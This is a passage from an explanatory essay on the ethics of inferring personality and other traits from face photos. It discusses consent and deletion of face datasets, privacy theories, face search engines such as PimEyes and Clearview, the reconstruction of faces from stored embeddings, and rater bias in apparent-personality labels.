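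In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang defend their use of public data. They say they used existing tools and standard methods, gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy, and felt an urgent need to warn policymakers and LGBTQ communities. This is a reasonable response to the charge that they built a weapon, but it doesn't address the complaint that they used thousands of people's faces without asking. They could have recruited volunteers, as Kachur and colleagues did, though the sample would probably have been smaller and less like typical dating profiles.

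A copyright licence does not show that the person in a photo agreed to its use. The person who grants the licence is usually the photographer, who may never have asked the person in the picture. Yet researchers often treat a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a picture, as if it also covered consent and ethics, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The owner of a web image is also hard to find, so *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) counts whoever put the image on a web page as its owner and assumes that this person respected any consent they had.

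### What researchers think, and what they have changed

In 2020, the journal Nature surveyed 480 researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, 193 of them (40%) said researchers should get specific informed consent from the people in face recognition datasets. Others thought it was enough to follow the image licence. For research into sensitive characteristics such as sexual identity, over 40% wanted informed consent and around 15% thought nobody should do it. Just under half wanted ethics boards to approve all face recognition research, but far fewer were confident that the boards were capable of doing this.

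So the respondents did not agree on whether consent is needed, even though people willing to answer questions about ethics may well care about it more than their colleagues do. Two thirds of the respondents worked in Europe or North America, and views elsewhere may differ.

Practice has changed somewhat. In 2019, after criticism, dataset creators took down several datasets, including the Brainwash footage and DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance video from Duke University. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the review board's guidelines. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed how people consented to the use of their data. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises researchers to find another dataset or not build the project if the consent does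 not extend to it.

Researchers have also built datasets with consent, but these tend to be small. One Japanese project, *Collection of 2429 constrained headshots of 277 volunteers for deep learning*, got good results at recognising gender and smiles, but those are much easier to see than conscientiousness. Larger consented sets exist, but researchers can't always use them. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) reports that a restrictive licence kept its researchers from using Casual Conversations, a set made with full informed consent. They tested on three scraped datasets instead and admitted this was an ethical problem.

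When researchers do ask, a fair number of people refuse. For *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations*, researchers filmed 32 people in debates and asked separately for permission to release the footage of their faces and voices. Eleven refused, even though they had already agreed to take part in the research. It is therefore hard to believe that everyone in a scraped dataset would have said yes.

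### What deletion can undo

Consent normally includes the right to change one's mind. If a participant in *HABIT* (2026), a set of videos for training robots, withdraws before publication, its creators delete every copy of the footage, including backups. If the participant withdraws after publication, the creators remove the footage from the sites they control within fourteen business days, but they warn participants that they cannot recall copies others have downloaded.

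Such copies can keep a dataset in use for years. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, then among the largest public face datasets, in April 2019, and told the press that "the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues found the original still available on two other sites. They also checked about a fifth of the papers that cited the dataset or its offshoots, and counted 54 uses in papers from 2020. They counted 73 such uses for DukeMTMC, which was withdrawn in the same month. Neither dataset's creators had clearly told people to stop using the data.

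By December 2022 only four GitHub projects still used MS-Celeb-1M, down from an earlier count of 21, according to *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023). The researchers searched for the dataset by name, so they would have missed any project that did not mention it.

Deleting a photo does not reverse its effect on a network that has already trained on it. The sure way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the network without their photos. Kachur and colleagues needed nine days to train their personality network, so they could not easily do this for every volunteer who changed their mind. A company that uses somebody else's network may not have the photos needed to retrain it. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the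 repositories passed that restriction on.

Regulators can order a company to delete the model itself. The best-known case concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, alleged that the company switched on face recognition automatically for most users and gave them no way to turn it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them until at least October 2019. It used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses under another name, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest.

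Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had left, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. It also had to get express consent before using face recognition on anyone's pictures in future. MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the settlement "an important course correction" because the agency had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep their algorithms. Deleting the models and algorithms is a stronger remedy than withdrawing a dataset, since the company loses what it gained from the photos.

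In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy. The FTC did not file its complaint and a proposed settlement until 30 March 2026. A week later, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The settlement included no fine, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

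In both cases the FTC could cite a broken promise. Nobody had promised anything to the people whose pictures came up in a search for "face photo", and most of them have no way to find out that their pictures were used to train a network.

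## Is predicting a trait from a public photo an invasion of privacy, and can consent permit it?

A trained network can score people who were never in its training data. The business-school graduates in the LinkedIn study had posted their photos for recruiters, colleagues and anyone else to see, so nobody had to break into an account to get them. But the software gave the researchers an estimate of how neurotic each graduate was, which people don't usually put on a professional profile. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether such an estimate invades privacy.

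### The case that nothing was taken

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) argues that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Mainz calls this the Inference Principle. In one of the paper's examples, Jones tells his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, learns that owners of that type of truck mostly vote Republican, and concludes that Jones very probably does too. Jones wanted to keep his politics private, but he chose to talk about the truck and Tim obtained the data legitimately, so it is hard to say at which step Tim did anything wrong. The same argument applies if Jones posts a photo of his face instead of talking about his truck.

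Mainz borrows the form of this argument from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Mainz also draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote in 1975 that you can violate a man's privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not simply by knowing something about him. If she is right, any violation must lie in how someone gets the knowledge.

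The philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, whom Mainz is answering, think people give up their privacy only over information they mean to make public. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote genetic research. She doesn't realise that a specialist can detect from it the rare disorder she has been hiding. In their view, a researcher who infers the disorder violates her right to privacy. She is in much the same position as someone who posts a portrait without knowing that software might guess their sexual orientation from it.

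Mainz objects that on this view Sherlock Holmes would wrong Annabel merely by deducing her illness from her stories at a party, a consequence that Rumbold and Wilson accept. Worse, if Tim knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion about truck owners, he would have to cover his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck. These are good objections to a rule about private thoughts, but they have much less force against applying the rule to software, because scoring 96,000 faces is a deliberate act.

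Mainz's own argument also has a gap, because it works only if every step is unobjectionable. Running the model is one of those steps, so Mainz assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Another philosopher, Lauritz Munch, sees no good reason to distinguish, in terms of privacy, between learning something by statistical inference and learning it with an X-ray device. Mainz replies briefly that an inference from legitimately obtained information is not a violation, which mostly restates the principle.

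The principle also permits less than it first seems to. Mainz defends only correct inferences, and accepts that Facebook may act wrongly if it uses its inferences to manipulate voters. Mainz also suggests that information obtained by deception isn't legitimately obtained. That exception would probably cover an app that asks for a selfie so that users can try on sunglasses, while its owner plans to score their personalities.

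### What changes when software does the looking

People judge strangers' faces all the time, and Tkachenko and Jedidi note that one could liken facial analysis to a person's keen inspection of a picture. The best-known reason to reject that comparison comes from the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. In her theory of contextual integrity, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, which is different from secrecy. As Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, explains, a flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social context, such as medicine or friendship. Anyone who wants to check this has to specify five things. Four of them are the subject, the sender, the recipient and the type of information. The fifth is the "transmission principle", the condition on which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality. For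 a LinkedIn photo, the comparison might look like this:

| | A recruiter looks at a profile | An employer buys a trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the graduate | the graduate |
| Sender | the graduate | a software vendor |
| Recipient | a recruiter | an employer |
| Type of information | appearance, education, jobs | estimated personality |
| Transmission principle | the graduate chose to publish it | the vendor sells it, perhaps without telling the graduate |

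The photo is the same in both cases, but the sender, the type of information and the transmission principle have changed. Nissenbaum uses this method against the argument that "public is public". Defenders of street cameras say that any passer-by can see people in the street anyway. She replies that the camera removes reciprocity, because people can no longer see who is looking at them. Similarly, one company that records the contents of your shopping cart every time is different from ten people who each glimpse it once.

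A score stored in a database also lasts until somebody changes it, whereas a person who misjudges a face at a party may change their mind after five minutes of conversation. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, warn that an inferred profile can follow a person from one system to another and affect how others treat them years later. They quote the philosopher Luciano Floridi on the right to start again without "records that mummify one's personal identity forever".

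Mainz sees no difference in principle between a company that infers things about millions of people and a person who infers them about a few friends. That may be true of whether they violate anyone's rights, but it is less convincing about harm. Ten recruiters who judge faces for themselves will make different mistakes, so a candidate who fails with one may succeed with another. If all ten use the same software, a candidate it misjudges will fail with all of them.

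Nissenbaum's "food chain" describes how analysts derive revealing data from more mundane data. The American retailer Target, for example, used shopping records to work out which customers were probably pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold the shopping records, they may also hold the conclusion. Nissenbaum thinks this confuses what is possible with what is morally defensible. If the norms carry over at all, she suggests, it is common sense to apply the norms for the conclusion to the records, so that vitamin purchases that reveal a pregnancy get some of the protection that pregnancy gets.

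The first half of this argument applies well to faces. If people expect to decide for themselves who learns their politics, software that guesses their politics from a photo violates that expectation. The second half is harder to apply, because people can't keep their faces private as they would a medical record. They need to show their faces to be recognised and trusted, so any restriction would have to apply mainly to the software.

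Nissenbaum also points out that a label can affect people without describing anything real. Data brokers invented the category "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people in the countryside with low net worth, who may see fewer special offers because of it. A conscientiousness score could similarly affect someone's prospects even if it measured only picture quality.

Some people doubt that contextual integrity gives usable answers. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, says its supporters judge a new technology by first finding an older practice that resembles it, as when they compared search engines with public libraries. The judgment of face scoring depends heavily on which practice is chosen. The software seems harmless compared with a recruiter's glance at a photo, but much less so compared with a personality test that an employer gives without telling the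 candidate. Diamantis predicts that well-funded companies would usually win arguments over such comparisons in court.

Nissenbaum had already dropped the requirement to compare a new practice with an older one. Her approach lets an evaluator map the flow of information and then directly consider the interests of the people affected, wider political values and the purposes of the context. This avoids the search for an analogy but leaves even more to the evaluator's discretion. Her theory is very useful for identifying what changes when software scores a photo, but less useful for deciding whether the change is acceptable.

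### Exposed or mislabelled

A prediction can reveal something a person has kept from their employer or family, or wrongly attribute a trait to them.

Used on the general population, Wang and Kosinski's model would wrongly flag several straight men for every gay man it correctly identified. In a country that punishes homosexuality, all of them could be in danger. Denying that they are gay would help none of them, because a gay man in hiding would say the same thing as a straight man. The model's poor accuracy does give the gay men some protection, but only if whoever has the results knows how unreliable they are.

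Many people will never learn that a score exists, and those who do may have no way to disprove it. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish inferences that someone can check from those that nobody can. If a company wrongly infers that a person owns a home, that person can send it evidence, but they can't disprove a prediction that they will default on a loan in the next five years. Trait scores are closer to the loan prediction. A person could offer the results of a personality questionnaire, but a vendor can answer that people flatter themselves on questionnaires.

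They propose a new legal right to reasonable inferences. Before using a high-risk inference at scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. An inference would count as high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or if it is hard to verify and used for an important decision. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable, although the organisation would not have to change them. Germany once had similar rules for credit scoring, which required scientifically sound methods and forbade predictions based on a person's address alone.

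Face-based scores would almost certainly qualify as high-risk. The proposal would force vendors to publish their reasons, which is clearly better than scoring people in secret. But it would leave room for argument about how reliable a score must be. A vendor could cite even a correlation as weak as the one Kachur and colleagues found as evidence of reliability, because it is not due to chance.

Wachter and Mittelstadt also insist that a practice does not become justified because people have come to expect it. This is a useful warning for anyone who relies on social norms, because an objection based only on people's expectations would weaken if face scoring became routine.

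### What consent would have to look like

Consent seems to make scoring someone's photo less objectionable, but it counts only if the person knows what they are agreeing to, agrees to that in particular, is free to refuse and can later change their mind. Someone who posts a portrait on LinkedIn has agreed to let visitors look at it, but not to a personality assessment, just as Annabel did not agree to a diagnosis.

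A vendor could ask for consent directly, but it would struggle to explain what it was asking for. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes a "transparency paradox", in which a notice simple enough to understand leaves out details that matter, and a complete one would confuse even sophisticated users. Often the vendor doesn't know the details itself. Tkachenko and Jedidi did not expect a face photo to reveal whether the person in it preferred an iPhone, so they could hardly have warned their participants about it.

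Details that are harmless separately can also be revealing together. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues had vision-language models (general-purpose AI models that take images and text) rate the privacy risk of thousands of pictures. Even the leading models tended to underestimate the risk from combined details, so it seems unfair to expect people posting holiday photos to judge it better.

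Specific consent would mean asking separately about personality, politics, sexual orientation and whatever else the software predicts. Free consent requires that people can refuse without losing something they need, and it is doubtful that a job applicant can. European law also discourages services from demanding more data than they need. People can avoid posting photos of themselves, but this keeps them out of much of online life and may not work, since friends and strangers can still take and post photos of them.

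Consent to face scoring is especially hard to take back. People can replace a leaked password, but a face is difficult to change and is visible whenever its owner goes out. Deleting a photo may achieve little, because different pictures of the same person tend to get similar scores. Even if a company deleted a score, someone could roughly recreate it from a friend's snapshot.

### Other people's consent

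A model trained on data from people who agreed can also score people whom nobody asked. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority". Target's analysts started with the few customers who had told the company they were expecting a baby by signing up to its baby shower registry. They looked for shopping habits that set these women apart, then searched for the same habits among customers who had not told Target they were expecting.

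Face scoring works the same way. Kachur and colleagues' volunteers had consented, but an updated version of the software later scored nearly eight times as many graduates. If one volunteer had refused, the network would have had one fewer example, but it could still have scored that person from any photo.

Barocas and Nissenbaum observe that refusing consent protects a person less as the people who do consent become more representative of the population. An unrepresentative group of volunteers doesn't protect people outside it much either, since they will probably still be scored, but less accurately.

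Mainz answers this too, pointing out that people constantly use what they know about one person to guess things about another, for instance when they assume that friends share political views. If that violated privacy, everyone would be violating it all the time. This is a reasonable defence of the inference, but it doesn't show that consent permits it. The graduates' consent is needed only if the Inference Principle is false, and in that case the Russian volunteers can't give it for them.

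Barocas and Nissenbaum still see a role for consent, and compare it with consent in medicine. By the time a patient signs a form for an unusual or risky treatment, experts have already judged that the likely benefits justify the risks, and the signature does not replace that judgment. For face scoring, this would mean deciding which predictions a company may offer at all before asking anyone for consent. That seems right, because a consent form can't settle what a company owes to people who never see it.

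### How people react

Survey research suggests that people don't treat public information as free for any use. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short scenarios with varying details. Their judgments depended on all five parameters of her theory. She also reports that people have strong privacy expectations about some public records, such as whether someone voted in the last election. These results come from the theory's own author, but they count against the idea that people care only about whether information is secret.

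For *Through Their Eyes* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China about what vision-language models might infer from videos they post on social media. Most participants thought the models could work out location, age and gender. Five described fear, shock or a sense of violation. One was "dumbfounded" when a model identified the street from a photo of a pigeon. Eight worried that strangers could use a model to identify or harass them, and seven feared that advertisers or scammers would misuse their information.

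The participants also worried about wrong inferences. One imagined that a video filmed near the Batu Caves would lead a model to wrongly infer that they were a local Indian with an interest in Buddhism, and that others might then see this inference. However, the participants didn't object to every inference. One was happy for a model to class them as a student or a keen runner if this led to useful product recommendations, but didn't want companies to use their phone number or email address for marketing.

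Ten of the 17 people limited what they filmed or posted, and seven blurred or otherwise altered it. One said that "not filming is very effective", but four doubted that such measures would do much against advanced AI. Two valued their precautions partly for peace of mind.

The group was small and mostly students, and the interviews covered videos in general rather than personality scores from faces. People might be less concerned about those scores, since many already believe a face reveals something about character. The interviews are more useful for identifying people's objections than for estimating how common they are.

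Zhang and colleagues recommend that platforms ask for separate approval for each kind of inference. That would make consent more specific but give people more to read, and one participant guessed that 99% of users already don't read user agreements. The same participant suggested a reminder before each upload, with a single button to remove sensitive details.

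## Can a trait score be tied to a named person?

A low conscientiousness score can lose someone a job only if an employer knows, or thinks it knows, whose score it is. Removing names from face photos does little to prevent this, because the face identifies the person. Tsaprazlis and colleagues sort the details in pictures into four levels of privacy risk, and put a recognisable face in the top level with fingerprints and passport numbers. They put medical diagnoses and similar sensitive conclusions one level down. These don't identify anyone by themselves, but become harmful once someone connects them to a particular person.

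Tkachenko and Jedidi could release their participants' face photographs and survey answers without names, but how well this would protect the participants depends on how easily a stranger can use a photograph to find someone's name.

### From a photo to a name

Anyone can now look up a face in seconds with PimEyes, a search engine for faces. According to Koever (2026) in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, a user uploads one photo, ticks a few boxes to accept the terms and presses a button. PimEyes then shows photos of similar faces, with links to the web pages where it found them.

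A face search engine of this kind first turns the uploaded face into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Kachur and colleagues fed to their personality network. The company has already computed embeddings for the faces it found online and stored each with the address of the page where the face appeared. The engine compares the new embedding with the stored ones and shows the faces whose embeddings are closest, with links to their pages. It doesn't need names, because the user can open the links and read the name in a staff directory or under a newspaper photo.

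PimEyes advertises more than 10 billion images and results in under five seconds on its page *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*. It gives its accuracy as 99.5% in one place on the page and 98% in another, without explaining what either figure measures. Koever reports that a subscription with up to 75 searches a day costs €32.90 a month in Germany.

In a collection this large, even a tiny error rate produces many false matches. If the engine mistakes two different people for the same person with probability $f$, a search through $N$ pictures of other people should produce about

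$$N f = 10^{10}\times 10^{-6} = 10{,}000$$

false matches at an error rate of one in a million. Showing only the nearest faces hides most of these, but the user still has to judge whether the top results are the right person. Someone with no photos online may have only lookalikes among their results, and a careless user could attach their trait score to a stranger. The stakes are higher at FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, a rival service that invites users to compare a face with mugshots and pictures from sex-offender websites.

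Clearview AI also built its index from photos on the web, but sells access mainly to police and other government agencies. US immigration enforcement is a paying customer, according to Cushing and Masnick in *clearview*. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, an article about both Clearview and PimEyes, gives a headline figure of 60 billion faces. This figure is presumably Clearview's, since PimEyes claims far fewer.

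In September 2026 Clearview was testing a tool that automates the work done after a face match. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina) reports that the tool looks for a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes it as automated research into someone's background. If the face match is wrong, the tool will compile a file on the wrong person, and the added detail may make the mistake more convincing.

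Clearview is contesting a British fine. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company argues its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The argument about monitoring will be harder to make if Clearview starts selling the new tool.

### Face search in a pair of glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected face search to Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The glasses streamed video to a computer, which picked out faces and ran them through PimEyes. A language model extracted names from the pages PimEyes found, and people-search websites supplied addresses. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) describes strangers' names, home addresses and family members appearing on a phone before the students' train reached the next stop. CaraComp,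 which sells face recognition software, notes that the camera, the face matching and the people-search sites are each legal on their own.

The students did not release their code. Their demonstration showed that the chain can work, but not how often the glasses would fail or name the wrong person.

In June 2026 WIRED found code for a feature called NameTag in the app that accompanies Meta's glasses. The feature seemed designed to identify people in the camera's view, according to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. It did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology, although core components had been in the app since January. Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's discovery. By then the code was on 50 million phones, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code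 from its smart glasses app*.

In July Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring several uses for face identification, including help for visually impaired people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). That is a good use, and glasses that recognised only the wearer's friends could provide much of that help without naming strangers. But the students did not need this feature from Meta, because a camera and an outside search service were enough. In September Meta announced another camera-equipped model, aviator-style Ray-Ban glasses (Holt, 2026, *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2026*). The glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but Horne reports that some people physically disable it.

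### Linking without a face

A list of trait scores can identify people even without photos. Tsaprazlis and colleagues cite the finding that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans, so a table of scores that includes these details is not anonymous.

Photo-based scores carry a risk that questionnaire scores don't. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same picture, so someone with the same software could score named LinkedIn photos and look for identical rows in the supposedly anonymous table. Rounding the scores to one decimal place would make this much harder, because many people would share the same five numbers.

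A photo may also be linked to a person through the camera that took it. Each image sensor responds to light slightly unevenly, and Tkachenko and Jedidi cite research that could identify an individual smartphone from a single image. If that holds up, an anonymous photo could be matched to one with a name attached from the same phone, even if neither shows a face. Tkachenko and Jedidi are not certain that their own networks detected such patterns, and telling an iPhone from a Galaxy is much easier than telling one iPhone from another. Sensor patterns are part of the image itself, unlike metadata such as location and camera model, which is relatively easy to erase.

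### What a stored embedding gives away

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, tested how much embeddings retain besides the expression and head angle that Tom White recovered. They ran two public photo collections through both FaceNet and ArcFace, popular face recognition networks that produce 128 and 512 numbers per face, respectively. They then trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from those numbers alone, using about 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing, with nobody appearing in both parts.

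They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without an attribute, so guessing scores 50%. An attribute counted as easily predictable if accuracy was above 90% on all the test faces. It counted as predictable if accuracy passed 90% only on the half of the predictions about which the classifier was most confident. Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 were neither. These are some of the results on all test faces from the larger collection, which has over 200,000 celebrity photos:

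| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Lipstick | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Terhörst and colleagues were surprised that accessories and hair, which face recognition should ignore, were often easier to predict than the shape of the nose or face. The labels may partly explain this, since people agree more easily on whether someone wears glasses than on whether a nose is big.

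The total of 74 predictable attributes counts some, such as baldness, twice because it combines 40 labels from one collection with 73 from the other. The categories are also based on FaceNet's results, which were much better than ArcFace's on the smaller collection. There the classifier identified Black people with 95.3% balanced accuracy from FaceNet embeddings, but only 63.2% from ArcFace embeddings. Terhörst and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a shortage of training data. They had also discarded about half of that collection's labels as unreliable, which probably left the clearer cases. The main finding is still solid, because gender, glasses and make-up were highly predictable from both networks in the larger collection.

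None of the 113 attributes is a personality trait. Terhörst and colleagues list "social traits" as easily predictable, but they base this on earlier work by Parde and colleagues, who predicted 11 traits such as talkative, careless and anxious. People had assigned those traits to the faces, so Parde and colleagues were predicting apparent personality. Kosinski's 2021 study used embeddings to predict users' self-reported politics, which is more private.

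A company would need a trait model trained on embeddings from the same network to score people from the embeddings it already stores, since FaceNet and ArcFace embeddings aren't interchangeable. That may not be a big obstacle, because trained versions of both networks are public. The versions Terhörst and colleagues used were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset Microsoft withdrew in 2019.

### Rebuilding the face

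A neural network can learn to roughly reverse the calculation that turns a face into a list of 128 numbers, and so produce a face from the list. A database of such lists may therefore not be anonymous, though a company might describe it that way because the numbers don't look like a face. Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) tested such rebuilt faces in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*. A face recognition system set to wrongly accept one stranger in a thousand accepted 95% of the rebuilt faces as a match for the original photo, and 58% as a match for a different photo of the same person.

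The 58% figure matters more to someone looking for a name, because they would have to match the rebuilt face to other pictures. It does not apply to a search of the whole web, where an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 10 million false matches among 10 billion images. But in a search of a known company's 500 employees, the same error rate would produce only about one false match in every two searches.

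Someone with access to the original network can identify people from their stored embeddings without rebuilding their faces. They can compute embeddings from named photos and compare them with the stored ones. Removing the names from an embedding database therefore makes identification less convenient, but doesn't make the database anonymous.

### How well do the protections hold up?

Some developers try to remove attributes from embeddings by altering the numbers so that the system can still match people but a classifier can no longer tell, for example, their gender. Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) tested two such methods in *An Attack on Facial Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement* and could still recover gender with up to about 90% accuracy. This is possible because similar faces usually belong to people of the same gender, and an embedding must keep similar faces close together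 to remain useful for matching. Terhörst and colleagues also warn that when a classifier fails to find an attribute, the information may still be there in a form too complex for that classifier to learn.

People can also alter their photos before posting them. Blurring a face enough will stop a face search, but it may not stop trait inference, since Leuner's models still predicted sexual orientation better than chance from heavily blurred pictures. *Fawkes* (2020), by Shan, Wenger and colleagues, describes a free tool that makes barely noticeable pixel changes to mislead any face recognition model trained on the altered photos. In their tests, the tool prevented recognition more than 95% of the time.

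Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that using a tool to alter photos against facial recognition gives a false sense of security. A person alters a photo once, but the change must work against every network that anyone builds later. They found that newer networks could defeat the protection on older photos, and that a company with access to the tool could train its own network to recognize faces despite the changes. This objection seems decisive for photos that stay online for years. The tool also can't protect pictures that a person posted before using it or that friends post.

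Deletion works better, provided it covers both the photos and the embeddings. A company that deletes only the photos can still use the embeddings to predict attributes and approximately rebuild faces. If it deletes both, that database is no longer a threat, though copies elsewhere may be.

PimEyes offers an opt-out and FaceCheck.ID a removal form, but a person has to ask each search engine separately, and the photo stays on the original website. To exclude someone from its results permanently, an engine has to keep some record of their face so that it can recognise them in new pictures.

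Checking one's own exposure is also risky, because it usually means uploading another photo. PimEyes promises never to store uploads without permission. ClarityCheck, another lookup service, left a database of more than 9 million user images exposed, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* (August 2026).

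## Do these predictions repeat stereotypes?

An inaccurate trait score does more harm if the errors repeatedly affect the same kinds of people. This is likely when a model predicts apparent personality, because it learns from strangers' opinions and strangers share prejudices. Training on people's own questionnaire answers avoids this problem, but other problems remain.

### From first impression to score

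ChaLearn First Impressions, the set of 10,000 short YouTube clips, shows how prejudice gets into a model. Crowd workers saw two clips at a time and chose which person seemed, for example, friendlier or more organised, and which they would rather invite to a job interview. They judged about 345,000 pairs, with one worker per pair. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) compares these original choices by the apparent gender and ethnicity of the people in the clips.

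Most networks need one label per clip, so the dataset's creators had converted the choices into scores from 0 to 1. They used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each clip a strength $\theta$ such that raters choose clip $i$ over clip $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

A program finds the strengths that best fit the choices and rescales them. The table shows how often one group came out ahead of another, before and after this conversion:

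| Who came out ahead, and on what | Raters' choices | Converted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women over men, extraversion | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Women over men, openness | 53.6% | 59.6% |
| White over Black people, interview | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| White over Black women, interview | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| White over Black men, interview | 51.2% | 51.3% |

Jacques Junior and colleagues conclude that converting comparisons between clips into scores may magnify bias. Much of the increase probably comes from reduced noise rather than a fault in the conversion. A single choice is noisy, but each clip's score combines about 70 comparisons, so a small, consistent preference shows up more clearly. The network trains on the larger gap in scores whatever the cause.

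Among white people of the same gender, raters favoured the more attractive person, especially when both were women. They also tended to favour older men and younger women. The attractiveness figures came from another network, trained on the ratings of 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, so they have their own bias. Judgments of beauty depend on the observer's age and gender as well as on the person observed, according to *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019).

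*Explaining First Impressions* (2018) describes a competition to predict these labels. In the labels, 56% of women and 49.5% of men had above-average interview scores, as did 54% of white people and 44% of Black people. The winning system largely reproduced the labels' pattern by age and gender. Men's predicted chances of an invitation rose with age, while women's peaked at 25 to 32, compared with 19 to 24 in the labels. However, 84% of the test clips came from a video that had also supplied a training clip. The system may therefore have recognised some of the people or rooms, so its results are weaker evidence of how it would treat strangers.

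The results also look more like measurements of personality than they should. The organisers graded entries by subtracting the average error from 1. Even the worst entry got 0.87, partly because most labels lie close to the average, so the winner's 0.92 for the interview score doesn't mean it was 92% accurate. When the winning team's system only had to classify people as above or below average, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and "right" here only means that it agreed with the raters.

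### Are the raters prejudiced or perceptive?

Women might really be more extraverted than men, and the labels can't rule this out because nobody asked the people in the clips to describe themselves. Zhang and colleagues collected both self-reports and trained raters' scores for 646 people in video interviews, so the two can be compared.

When the raters heard answers to general questions, the interviewees' education accounted for 4.7% of the otherwise unexplained variation in their conscientiousness ratings. In the self-reports the figure was practically zero. The raters seem to have treated signs of education as signs of diligence, or the reverse. When the question was about keeping an organised workspace, the figure for the ratings fell to 0.8% and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that raters rely less on someone's background when they have something relevant to judge.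 They may therefore rely on it more when judging photos, which offer little relevant evidence.

Some of the group differences in the ratings also appeared in the self-reports. Gender accounted for 17.7% of the variation in rated emotionality and 13.2% in self-reported emotionality, so the raters did not simply invent that difference. Ethnicity made little difference to the ratings, but 467 of the participants were white, and the study could easily have missed a small effect.

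Zhang and colleagues had both kinds of label but used the raters' scores for their main test of AI models, reasoning that these better capture the visual and audio information available to a model. This makes sense if the aim is to imitate trained raters, but a model that does well on this test may have learned the raters' mistakes.

### Predicting the character of people who don't exist

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, generated 1,004 realistic faces of imaginary people. They recruited 4,157 online participants, about 70% of them white and most of them American, to rate the faces on 34 attributes, including age, trustworthiness, smartness and belief in God. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute, which gave 1,020,000 judgments.

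The image generator represents a face as 512 numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{512}$. For each attribute, the team predicted the average rating $y$ with a simple weighted sum:

$$y=w_0+w_1z_1+\dots+w_{512}z_{512}$$

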